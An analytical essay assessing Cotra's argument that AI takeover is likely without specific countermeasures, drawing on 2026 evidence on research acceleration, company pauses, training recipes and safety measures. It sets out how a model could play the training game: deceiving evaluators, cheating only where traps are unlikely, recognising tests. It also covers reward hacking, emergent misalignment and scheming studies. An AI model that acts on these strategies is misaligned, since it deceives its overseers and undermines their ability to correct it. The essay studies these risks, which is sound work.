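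The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling of the pace of progress would mean for individual researchers. (She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If both had contributed equally, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra used a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour, *L*, and computing power for experiments, *C*. She assumed the two are about equally important, so progress in methods is proportional to √(*L* × *C*). If *C* is no higher than it would have been anyway, making that progress *x* times as fast requires *x*² times as much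 labour, or four to nine times as much for Cotra's range.

Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guessed that AI was already multiplying researchers' labour by about ten. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure of about 12 in informal polls, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. If the acceleration compounds, superintelligence arrives within a year on Cotra's naive extrapolation.

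Faster research leaves less time to recognise a danger and agree on what to do, which makes a well-timed pause harder, though not impossible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR's findings look grim, but notes that the companies could still choose to stop, or others could stop them.

### Pauses and proposed limits

Anthropic has a threshold for this kind of acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more powerful models. As Cotra explains, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra thought it already had. In an amended filing on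 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

Anthropic did not stop developing AI. It had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the day before, and Observer reports that the amended filing disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Commitments that large give a company a strong reason to keep growing, although it could do so by using the computers to run existing models for more customers. But by the end of the month, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment.

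Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, The Indian Express reports, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump disagreed with it. Anthropic was less willing to slow down alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October filing as saying that it would accept outside evaluators on its own but would take the other steps only if the whole industry did. On the same reading, Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that improves AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. This is close to the pressure Cotra described in 2022, except that the feared competitor is another company instead of an authoritarian government.

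OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September for safety and security work. On 30 November its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed common standards so that a company would not fall behind its competitors for taking such precautions. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a plan in which developers would agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and would raise those limits as safety methods improved. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can monitor what a model is doing.

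Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as one measure of how capable a model is. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower scores. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

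Kaplan's last point is especially relevant to Alex, which learns to predict text and video before reinforcement learning on difficult tasks builds up its planning. A company could therefore stay within a limit on perplexity while making its model much better at carrying out long plans. OpenAI proposed using other evaluations alongside perplexity, so the problem is with one measure, not with agreed limits in general. If everyone able to build Alex kept to a limit well below the dangerous point, the racing forward assumption would be false.

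None of this settles whether the assumption is true, because the assumption concerns a later and more dangerous point. Until it reaches the edge of the dangerous zone, a company that intends to stop there will behave much like one that never intends to stop. METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. Pushing ahead from that point is consistent with both racing and the hope that Cotra attributed to safety researchers.

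The pauses are slightly more informative because they show that leading companies will sometimes accept a competitive disadvantage for safety. But stopping for weeks is much easier than giving up a model that could transform the economy, and neither company has had to decide whether to do that. When they do, the danger may be more obvious, but the reward for going ahead will also be greater.

Anthropic's experience with its own threshold is less encouraging about whether a developer could stop at the right moment. METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, and found that the company's public risk report in August understated the acceleration. The speed of progress is comparatively easy to measure, since a company can track benchmark scores over time. There is no comparable test for whether a model could defeat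 humanity, and Cotra pointed out that developers can't safely give a model a real opportunity for takeover to see what it would do.

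## The assumption that human feedback on diverse tasks scales

A company can't build Alex unless its training method works, even if it never pauses. The "HFDT scales far" assumption is that human feedback on diverse tasks works well enough to do this. Cotra called this plausible without defending it further, although much of what she later infers about Alex depends on it.

### Alex's training

Alex learns first by prediction and then by imitation, perhaps from recordings of the screens and keystrokes on Magma employees' laptops. By the end of the imitation stage, it can do roughly what people do on a computer, whereas an untrained network would press keys at random.

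Reinforcement learning follows. Cotra gives five examples of tasks, and most of them mix human opinion with some other measure.

| Task | What people judge | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics puzzles | How close the answer is to correct | Speed, computation used, length of the proof |
| Games such as chess, Go and poker | Whether the play looks sensible to experts | Score, chance of winning |
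| Writing software | Style, bugs found in review | Efficiency, errors that a compiler catches |
| Answering questions | Whether the answer seems true, helpful and not overconfident | None |
| Business advice | How promising the idea sounds, and whether it is legal and moral | How well things go when people act on it |

Of the five, business advice is the most like research. An evaluator can tell at once whether a plan sounds promising, but may have to wait months to find out whether it works.

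Episodes can be very long. In an appendix, Cotra imagines one in which Alex investigates an odd phenomenon, forms hypotheses, runs experiments, settles on an explanation and writes a paper, which could take many millions of steps. Neural networks in 2022 had trouble retaining information for that long. As a possible fix, she sketches a database that starts each episode empty and stores Alex's memories as it works. Alex could also keep notes in ordinary documents, as people do. Or Magma could break long episodes into shorter ones, though Cotra notes that this might also make a model less likely to seek power.

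### Why Cotra calls it a baseline

Every technique in Magma's method was already in use by 2022. Developers had used prediction to train the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E. They had trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. They had also used human feedback to teach models to follow instructions, and automatic scores to train many game-playing programs. Cotra thought that a team with an untrained network "with the appropriate architecture and size", enough computing power and enough money for human labour could potentially start training a model like Alex right away. But nobody knew what size was appropriate or whether anyone could afford it.

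Cotra left two kinds of technique out of the baseline because nobody had yet used them successfully to train a leading model. One is feedback on a model's internal computation instead of on its actions. For example, developers might penalise a model for thinking longer before it answers, on the theory that lying takes extra thought. The other is advanced AI-assisted supervision, which would let human judges reliably keep up with a model more capable than they are. WebGPT, an OpenAI model that searched the web to answer questions, arguably already gave people a little help of this kind, so she allowed simple versions of it in the baseline. Both techniques might be safer than the baseline, and many of the people working on them hope to prevent a takeover.

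Purely automatic reward is a different case. It falls outside HFDT altogether, baseline or not, because no human judgment enters into the reward.

### A recipe and a claim that it is enough

The assumption has two parts. The first is that companies train their leading models in roughly the way Magma trains Alex, and the second is that scaling up this training is enough to produce models that advance science on their own and then keep improving. Cotra's wording states only the second part, because it begins with "If HFDT is used". The first part comes from the story and from her closing summary of the argument, which is about an approach to AI that looks like scaling up baseline HFDT.

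It helps to separate whether companies use this recipe from whether it is sufficient, because the two questions need different evidence. We can check the first from what companies disclose about how they train their models. The only way to test sufficiency is to see how capable the resulting models become, and a disappointing model never quite refutes it, because the next one will be larger and might succeed.

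Most of what makes Alex dangerous follows from the assumption that human feedback on diverse tasks scales far enough to produce a model that can automate science. Cotra assumes that Alex can plan creatively, which she calls highly likely "given the premise that Alex is this powerful". A model that does original research has to find unexpected routes to distant goals, so assuming that Alex can do the research means assuming that it can plan this way. Alex's knowledge of its own situation largely follows from the same assumption. If Alex can automate science, it can read about as well as a smart human, so it can read about its own training.

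Cotra also argues from the recipe alone. A model that only has to predict *New York Times* wedding announcements can memorise them. To predict many genres very accurately, it needs something more general, such as a grasp of cause and effect or of how people think. Training on varied tasks should therefore move a model towards real understanding, but the argument doesn't show how far. GPT-3 learned from a huge variety of text, and Cotra pointed out that it still couldn't consistently predict a description of its own design and training.

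A reader who rejects sufficiency therefore has little reason to accept that Alex would understand its situation well enough to play the training game. That position was easier to hold in 2022 than it is now, because models that can't yet run a research programme on their own already have some of this self-knowledge. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) goes through OpenAI's safety report on two models it released in November. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor had. Recognising a test is only part of what Cotra meant by situational awareness, but Alex needs that part.

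### A reader who put the chance near zero

In a comment on the essay, a doctoral student in machine learning at Cambridge put the probability that baseline HFDT would lead to a system able to automate research at "approximately 0", and thought that most machine-learning researchers would agree. The student called the rest of the essay "well-reasoned iff you agree with the starting assumptions" ("iff" means "if and only if"), and so found it unclear what someone who didn't agree should take from it.

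When another reader asked for reasons, the student listed ten things such a system would have to do, based on Karnofsky's account of automated science. It would have to read papers, identify gaps, choose an open problem, generate hypotheses, think of experiments to test them, judge which are worth doing, carry them out, select a hypothesis based on the results, write a paper, and judge its quality. The student thought five of these needed major breakthroughs: generating hypotheses, thinking of experiments, judging experiments, selecting a hypothesis, and judging the paper.

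On all five, people find it hard to give good feedback, rewards are rare, and an episode may be extremely long. Reinforcement learning from human feedback had worked well with short episodes, constrained settings, and frequent, accurate rewards. The student cited a study in which performance dropped significantly as soon as feedback became sparse. HFDT might still produce a research assistant useful for drafting papers or controlling a laboratory robot, but people would have to supply the judgment.

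The student also argued from timing that most researchers must think the recipe is not enough. If it were enough, the student reasoned, transformative AI would very likely arrive within ten years, and most researchers didn't expect human-level AI that soon. This argument is weaker than it looks, because someone can think the recipe would work at a size that nobody will be able to afford for decades. Cotra said only that the chance of transformative AI within ten years was more than 5 percent.

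One of several readers who replied worked at OpenAI and said they had never knowingly met a machine-learning researcher with the student's view, but admitted that people with that view were less likely to be in their circles. The student, who had talked to academics and some people at DeepMind and Google Brain, answered that OpenAI had bet on this approach and would naturally attract people who believed in it. Neither sample is much evidence of what most researchers thought.

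Another reader said that the student's evidence couldn't justify a probability near zero, because it was mostly an expectation that hard tasks would stay hard as models grew. The reader added that in some fields, such as mathematics, checking an answer is much easier than finding it, so good feedback may be available even for very hard problems.

Another reader pointed out that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, was only five years old. In 2017 a sceptic could have argued in the same way that language models would never do things they were doing by 2022. The student replied that this argument would count against ever needing a breakthrough for anything. The two cases also differed in that the original transformer paper had already tested a small and a large version and found that the large one did much better, while early work on human feedback gave no similar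 sign that scale would overcome rare rewards and long episodes. The other reader then said only that breakthroughs might or might not be necessary, and that if they came, they might not change Cotra's general picture.

The student was right that the evidence of 2022 didn't show the recipe working on anything like research. But putting the chance near zero is harder to defend, because that requires a reason why no amount of scale or variety could help, and a list of tasks that are currently hard doesn't provide one.

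### What the undefended premise costs

For a reader like this, Cotra's conditional claim can be true and still have almost no bearing on the risk. If all three assumptions together have a 0.1 percent chance of holding, takeovers under them can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the total, however likely takeover would be if they did hold. If the chance is exactly zero, the claim has no value at all under the usual definition,

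P(*T* | *A*) = P(*T* and *A*) / P(*A*),

because it would mean dividing by zero.

Someone who is almost certain that the recipe can't automate science will also struggle to imagine a world in which it does. They would have to conclude that they had badly misunderstood how these models learn, and would then have little confidence in their views about what else the training produced. This makes it harder for them to follow Cotra's reasoning from Alex's training to Alex's behaviour, because they can no longer trust their own understanding of how models learn, which would have been their best guide.

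She could have reduced this drawback by saying which parts of her argument still hold if the recipe needs a breakthrough. She comes close in an appendix, where she says her main points don't depend on the details of Alex's design but do rely on a few general properties, including flexible inputs and outputs and a memory that lasts over many steps. The student's missing breakthroughs would presumably produce a system with those properties, since it would need them for research. If fallible judges still rewarded it, much of her argument about the training game would apply. But if the breakthrough were a way to give reliable feedback on long research projects, it might remove the errors that Alex exploits.

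Cotra was mainly writing for people who already thought the recipe might work, so leaving the premise undefended cost her little with them.

### The recipe in 2026

The biggest change in training since 2022 has been the growth of reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek described an early public example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took a model trained to predict text and rewarded it for correct final answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. This version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 71 percent accuracy on a hard American school mathematics competition. For the more polished R1, DeepSeek added worked examples and a reward based on which answers people prefer.

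Cotra's footnotes allow for most of this. She expected companies to combine human feedback with automatic signals, such as whether code compiles, and used the name HFDT only because she thought human judgment would be especially important. Elsewhere she lists other models' outputs as a possible source of reward, and counts the people who write the code that delivers reward among the humans who control the reward. By her definition, R1 counts as HFDT, but R1-Zero does not because its reward is purely automatic.

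It is harder to say whether human judgment is still central, because leading companies reveal little about how they combine rewards from different sources. This matters for Cotra's argument because Alex learns to deceive in the lab largely by exploiting evaluators' mistakes. Flattery doesn't work on automatic checks such as compilers, but these checks have gaps that a model can exploit. If a program's tests cover only ten inputs, a model can earn full reward with code that works only on those ten.

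An AI grader falls somewhere in between. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression and doesn't show how OpenAI trained the model, but it describes the sort of behaviour Cotra expected, with an AI in place of the human judge.

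So the recipe has held up fairly well. Cotra had already counted reinforcement learning from automatic rewards among her existing techniques and had given Alex olympiad mathematics to practise on, which weakens the objection that training on checkable answers was the kind of breakthrough the student had in mind. The novelty was mostly in how well such training worked for language models.

### How much research AI could do in 2026

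Some of the best evidence on sufficiency comes from AI companies' own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) says the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

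A November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents finish a task without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents during those months, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

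Agents finished 35 percent of the longer tasks, more than the roughly 21 percent (0.46 × 0.46) we would expect if each were two shorter tasks in a row with independent chances of success. Agents may be correcting some of their own mistakes, or researchers may be choosing easier work when they assign long tasks. Either way, a research project that lasts months is a much longer sequence of tasks, and Cotra's assumption requires a model that can complete it alone.

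Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives success rates of 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing code to run finished models. Agents completed 29 percent of attempts to build environments for training and testing models, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That figure is relevant to HFDT because Cotra thought it might fail if developers couldn't create enough hard and varied tasks.

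The weaknesses match the student's list quite closely. TechRadar names research judgment and experiment planning among the things agents still struggle with. OpenAI said in September that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. (This last measure could mislead, since an important decision may take only a sentence.)

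AI's role in producing new ideas is changing quickly. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked its researchers who had come up with the central ideas behind two recent models. Those who worked on the first stage of training credited people with all the ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said that Codex had supplied key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are a few people's recollections, but they concern the ability to come up with new ideas,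 which the student thought was out of reach.

Mathematics gives more dramatic evidence. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz notes that the proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

After this, it is very hard to maintain that such models can't generate creative new ideas. But the proof avoids several of the student's difficulties. Mathematicians had chosen the problem long before, nobody had to design an experiment, and Lean could settle whether the result was correct. The student's critic had pointed to this exception in 2022. In biology or economics, a researcher can't use a program to settle whether a hypothesis is correct.

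By late 2026, then, a probability near zero for the recipe was no longer reasonable, while the full sufficiency claim was still unproven. The student's remaining point was that a system which leaves the judging to people can't transform science. Suppose AI does a share *p* of the work on a project in negligible time, and people do the rest at their old pace. The project then goes

1 / (1 − *p*)

times as fast. If people keep only the judging, and it takes up a tenth of the work, research speeds up tenfold. In practice the gain would be smaller, because experiments take time and computing power, and OpenAI itself expects the least automatable tasks to become the bottleneck. Still, AI could transform science before it can do science alone. People would then keep some of the control that Magma's staff lose, but they would have up to ten times as many results to judge each year.

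## The assumption of naive safety effort

In Cotra's story, the people who judge Alex's work also do most of the work of making it safe, and they take that job seriously. Magma doesn't want Alex to lie, steal from customers, break the law or promote extremism. Its leaders won't deploy Alex until it meets their standards for safety and ethics. Magma's safety effort is naive only because it stops at behavioural safety, which means good conduct in training and tests.

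### How Magma corrects Alex

Suppose Magma's researchers notice that Alex gives deceptive answers to a certain kind of question. They form a theory about the cause and change the training. They might add questions that many people would answer deceptively and penalise Alex for doing the same, or tell evaluators to punish deception more heavily. They might also add a much broader range of questions, hoping to fix the problem indirectly.

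The researchers then retrain Alex and test it on opportunities to misbehave that they kept out of the training data. Without this test, they couldn't tell whether Alex had become more honest or had only learned the right answers to particular questions. If the problem comes back, they start again.

Companies were already improving commercial models this way in 2022. Cotra expects the method to eliminate any bad behaviour that people can understand and test for, which is why Alex passes every safety test.

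If Alex misbehaves in none of 1,000 held-out cases, we can be 95 percent confident that its rate of misbehaviour in similar cases is below about 0.3 percent (roughly 3 divided by the number of cases). But that limit doesn't apply to situations that Alex can tell apart from a test, such as a real chance to escape human control.

### The six basic measures

Cotra lets Magma use six kinds of safety measures: better feedback, better instructions, required justifications, more diverse training, adversarial training, and training out bad behaviour after it appears. In the essay's *Appendices*, she explains how each might help and how Alex could get around it.

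Magma could improve its feedback by having well-informed people judge how Alex treats less informed ones. In one of Cotra's examples, Alex answers questions from people who believe the Earth is flat, and people who know it is round decide its reward for honesty. Magma could extend this into a chain, with sixth-graders judging Alex's conversations with third-graders, ninth-graders judging its conversations with sixth-graders, and so on. Alex might then learn to always be honest in case somebody wiser is judging. But Alex would know that the chain has to end with the best panel Magma can assemble, and it can act as if that panel were judging every answer.

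Better instructions can be as simple as telling Alex to win a game without cheating, instead of just telling it to win. Magma could also ask Alex to act as a very wise and ethical person would. Similar prompts tended to make GPT-3's answers more accurate. But Alex knows that ordinary people give the rewards, so it would do what they imagine a very wise person would do.

Requiring justifications works well in mathematics, where proofs are easy to check. In economics or policy, the evidence leaves much more room for interpretation, and the argument people find most persuasive may be wrong. Debate is one proposed method for breaking hard claims into easier ones. The only systematic study of it that Cotra knew of used human debaters and concluded that dishonest ones often had a winning strategy.

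More diverse training is meant to keep a model from learning the wrong lessons. Researchers once trained an agent to collect a gem in a maze where the gem was always yellow, and the agent learned to seek yellow objects. Gems of many colours would probably have taught it to look for gems. Similarly, Magma could use evaluators from many backgrounds so that Alex can't exploit the biases of one group. Cotra thinks the added uncertainty might often make Alex less manipulative. But Alex could still look for clues about who is judging, and flattery works on nearly everyone. The variety would also give Alex more practice at working out what earns reward in unfamiliar situations.

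In adversarial training, Magma could set a trap by giving Alex an apparent chance to hack the website where evaluators enter their scores, then penalising it for taking the chance. This would probably deter Alex from taking some real opportunities too. But people can only build traps out of things they understand. If Alex finds a security flaw that it is confident nobody at Magma could have recognised, it can be fairly sure the opportunity is real.

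Finally, Magma can train out bad behaviour by replacing the original reward with a large penalty. Alex would then learn to care about its reward after all revisions, and to avoid tricks that somebody might discover later.

### One argument against all six

Cotra's underlying argument is the same each time: the measure changes what earns reward, but it doesn't make honesty the best policy. For each training situation *i*, let *h*ᵢ be the reward for behaving honestly and *d*ᵢ the reward that Alex can expect from its best dishonest option. A model that is always honest earns the sum of all the *h*ᵢ. A model that plays the training game chooses the better option each time, so it earns

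Σ max(*h*ᵢ, *d*ᵢ) ≥ Σ *h*ᵢ.

Honesty earns as much total reward as playing the training game only if there is no situation in which Alex can see that dishonesty would earn more. Even in that case, Cotra thinks training would be more likely to produce a model that plays the training game, but she does not defend this in the essay.

Traps show how a measure can improve behaviour and still leave this problem in place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cheating gains Alex 1 point if the opportunity is real and costs it 9 points if the opportunity is a trap. If *p* is the chance of a trap, cheating pays on average when

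(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 9 > 0,

which means when *p* is below 10 percent. If half of all opportunities are traps and Alex can't tell which, it does best never to cheat. But if Alex can pick out a group of opportunities of which only 1 percent are traps, cheating on those earns it 0.9 points each time. The traps have taught Alex to be honest except where it is nearly certain of getting away with it.

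The inequality doesn't give the size of the difference, which matters because training doesn't always find the policy with the highest reward. Cotra grants that training might produce an honest model if it got almost as much reward as a dishonest one and honesty was also simpler to learn. She expects the difference to be too large for that, because people's blind spots and biases are large. A basic measure could therefore help by shrinking the difference, even if it never closed it. Her argument shows that Magma can't rely on such help, but it doesn't show that the measures are useless.

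Cotra's argument also casts doubt on whether using all six together would make Magma much safer. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether different safety techniques fail independently or share the same failures. If each of six measures had a 30 percent chance of failing, and they failed independently, all six would fail at once less than 0.1 percent of the time. If they always failed together, that would happen 30 percent of the time. If Cotra is right, Magma's measures are probably closer to the second case, since all six depend on people recognising bad behaviour.

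### A model trained by the medieval Church

In Cotra's example of the medieval Church, Alex earns more reward by hiding that the Earth goes round the Sun. Suppose the Church sincerely wants an honest model and improves its feedback by appointing the brightest scholars of the age as judges. They share the Church's mistake, so Alex still earns more reward by lying to them. Suppose the Church then requires Alex to justify its answers. The scholars defer to scripture and papal declarations when sources of evidence conflict, so Alex does better by quoting the Bible than by citing measurements of the planets.

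Cotra applies the example only to these two measures, but the others do no better. If the Church tells Alex to answer as a wise person would, Alex says what the scholars expect a wise person to say. A wider range of judges doesn't help, because they all make the same mistake. Suppose each judge's error has a shared part *b* and an independent part of typical size *s*. The average of *n* judges is then off by *b*, plus or minus about *s*/√*n*, so adding judges shrinks only the independent part. Traps and later penalties make things worse, since the Church would use them to punish Alex for telling the truth.

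The Church is a convenient example for Cotra because it was certain of its answer and treated disagreement as a moral failing. Magma could instead tell its evaluators to reward well-argued disagreement. That would help with any error Magma suspects it might be making, but it may also make errors it doesn't suspect. Cotra writes that it would be very surprising if Magma's engineers didn't also mistake some truths for dangerous or immoral lies.

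### Measures beyond the baseline

Cotra also lists seven ideas for going beyond "taking the appearance of good behavior at face value". Three of them are more ambitious versions of basic measures.

| | Basic measure | Measure beyond the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges | Hire more thoughtful and better-informed people | Train judges to resist manipulation, and have them reward honest procedures more than good results |
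| Traps | Give the model apparent chances to lie, cheat or hack | Make the model believe that a takeover is possible, with another model's help in finding convincing scenarios |
| Explanations | Ask the model to justify its actions | Study its internal workings to learn its motives |

The other four have no close counterpart among the basic measures. A company could tighten its computer security so that a model can't tamper with its own rewards. It could have different kinds of models check one another. Some might predict signs of a takeover, such as what the security cameras in data centres will show, while others earn rewards for exposing the takeover plans of other models. It could look for a training process that avoids the problem even for arbitrarily powerful models. Or it could train only models that are too weak to take control, and use their advice to solve the problem for stronger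 models or to work out how to ban stronger models internationally.

The last idea also contradicts the racing forward assumption, since a company that deliberately keeps its models too weak to take over is not racing forward. Cotra says everything on the list "might help more". She thought research on reading a model's intentions was at an early stage.

### Where basic measures end

Cotra distinguishes basic from specific measures in several ways. Basic measures are ones that developers had established by 2022 or could adopt with very little change, and Magma uses them only as far as it must to make Alex fit for commercial use. Specific measures are special efforts that a company makes because it fears a takeover, and they look beyond a model's outward behaviour. In 2022 these criteria mostly classified measures the same way, but they can conflict. A company might adopt a new technique for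 monitoring what its models are thinking for an ordinary commercial reason, such as customers wanting to know why an agent deleted their files. Another company might fear a takeover and respond by hiring twice as many evaluators, which is an established measure.

What counts as ordinary practice also changes. By July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was probing the internal monitoring systems of leading AI companies for weaknesses. In October it published its views on which technical practices those companies most urgently needed. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that it now requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training". If every company adopts such measures, they will eventually seem as basic as asking evaluators to penalise lies.

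If "basic" means whatever is normal at the time, Cotra's claim changes as practice improves. If every company in 2035 could reliably read its models' motives and routinely did so, a company that did only this would be making a naive safety effort, yet there would be no good reason to expect a takeover. If "basic" stays tied to 2022, the claim keeps its meaning but describes fewer and fewer companies. The second reading fits the essay better, because Cotra's argument concerns the measures that were basic in 2022. On that reading, a leading company in late 2026 probably doesn't strictly satisfy the assumption, though its extra measures might not work.

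### Could the claim be true by definition?

According to the essay's title, takeover is likely "without specific countermeasures". If a specific countermeasure is anything that would prevent a takeover, this is close to saying that takeovers happen unless something prevents them. If Magma deployed Alex and all went well for fifty years, a defender of the claim could say that Magma's evaluators must have been so careful that their work amounted to a specific countermeasure. If defenders can always reply this way, nothing could count against the claim.

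Cotra's expectation that basic safety measures would fail can be tested, because she named six such measures in advance and did not define them by whether they work. If a company used only those six on models able to defeat humanity, and the models never tried, that would be evidence against her. Critics can also dispute her reason for expecting failure without waiting for such a test. For example, they could argue that training favours honest models even when dishonesty earns slightly more reward.

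This answer works for clear cases, but the six measures can each be applied more or less thoroughly. Cotra says that removing every opportunity to benefit from dishonesty would seem to require "particularly clever training schemes, extraordinary caution, or both". Having a hundred experts spend a week on each answer would count both as better feedback, which is on the basic list, and as extraordinary caution. Her standard of commercial fitness helps a little, since no company needs that much review to sell a chatbot.

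It might be clearer to classify measures by how they work. A measure would be basic if it only changes the rewards for behaviour that people can see. The claim that no basic measure is enough would then not be true merely by definition. This classification doesn't quite match Cotra's, because it would count training judges to resist manipulation as basic. But it would prevent measures from being reclassified whenever they became popular.

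### Reward hacking and wider misbehaviour

Nobody has trained a model like Alex, so experiments can't directly test whether the basic measures would prevent a takeover. But they can test the weaker claim that everyday safety training can leave deeper misbehaviour in place.

Some of this research starts from reward hacking, which is earning reward in a way the developers didn't intend, such as writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. This may be only a nuisance, but a model that learns it might also learn broader misbehavior. Betley and colleagues had already seen a similar effect in 2025, when they trained models on examples of insecure code. The models went on to assert that humans should be enslaved, give malicious advice and act deceptively. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*,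 it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen. Those models learned by imitating examples, though, while Alex's reward hacking would come from reinforcement learning.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of emergent misalignment that came closer to Magma's method. They combined reinforcement learning in real coding environments from Anthropic's production training with training on synthetic documents, which are texts written to give a model particular knowledge or beliefs. This produced strong and consistent emergent misalignment.

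A later study, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), found the same connection. Misalignment clearly increased around when models began to hack their rewards, and models that never learned to hack showed no such increase. The study also tested a simple remedy called inoculation prompting, in which instructions given during training presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Models trained this way still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never hacked.

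Inoculation prompting is hard to place in Cotra's scheme. It only changes the model's instructions, which is a basic measure, but researchers use it specifically to prevent misalignment. It is also almost the opposite of her example, in which Magma tells Alex not to cheat. Her inequality doesn't cover how it works. Cheating still earns more reward than honesty, but the model seems to learn something different from that reward. It is unclear whether this would work on Alex. Alex might respect the difference between permitted and forbidden cheating, or it might learn only to pursue reward and treat the instructions as another clue about how to get it.

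*Shallow Beliefs* also tried to produce the same effect by giving a model the belief in advance. The researchers trained it on synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with being aligned. The model then expressed this belief much more often, even in debates and under adversarial questioning, but the training did not protect it against emergent misalignment. That should worry a company like Magma, which relies heavily on asking its model questions and rewarding the right answers.

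*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment* also provides evidence that reward hacking needn't lead to anything worse. In its experiment, a model learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. The model sometimes found new hacks in unfamiliar environments but did not become broadly misaligned. What it learned generalised very little beyond seeking success or reward when that was fairly easy. This counts against the idea that cheating on code naturally makes a model malicious. It is less of a problem for Cotra's story, because Alex doesn't need to be malicious and a model that takes easy opportunities for reward is a weak version of what she describes.

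*Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can seem to remove emergent misalignment but only hide it behind contextual triggers, which are features of a situation that bring the bad behaviour back.

### Training against covert behaviour

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported an attempt to train deception out of the models o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. As a proxy for scheming, the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts task-relevant information.

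The researchers gave the models a short list of principles and trained them to read it and reason about it before acting. The principles rule out covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to report violations and ask humans when in doubt. The researchers hoped a model reasoning from principles would behave well for the right reasons, and not only when it expected scrutiny. They then tested the models in more than 180 independently built environments that differed from the ones used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

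However, the training also made the models more aware that they were being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers edited this awareness out of a model's written reasoning, and rarer when they added it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising tests. For this to explain all of the improvement, o3 would have to recognise about 97 percent of the tests in which it would otherwise have acted covertly (1 − 0.4/13 ≈ 0.97). This assumes that o3 never recognised a test before the training, and that afterwards it behaved perfectly when it recognised one and as before when it didn't. A rate of 97 percent is high, so at least some of the improvement was probably real.

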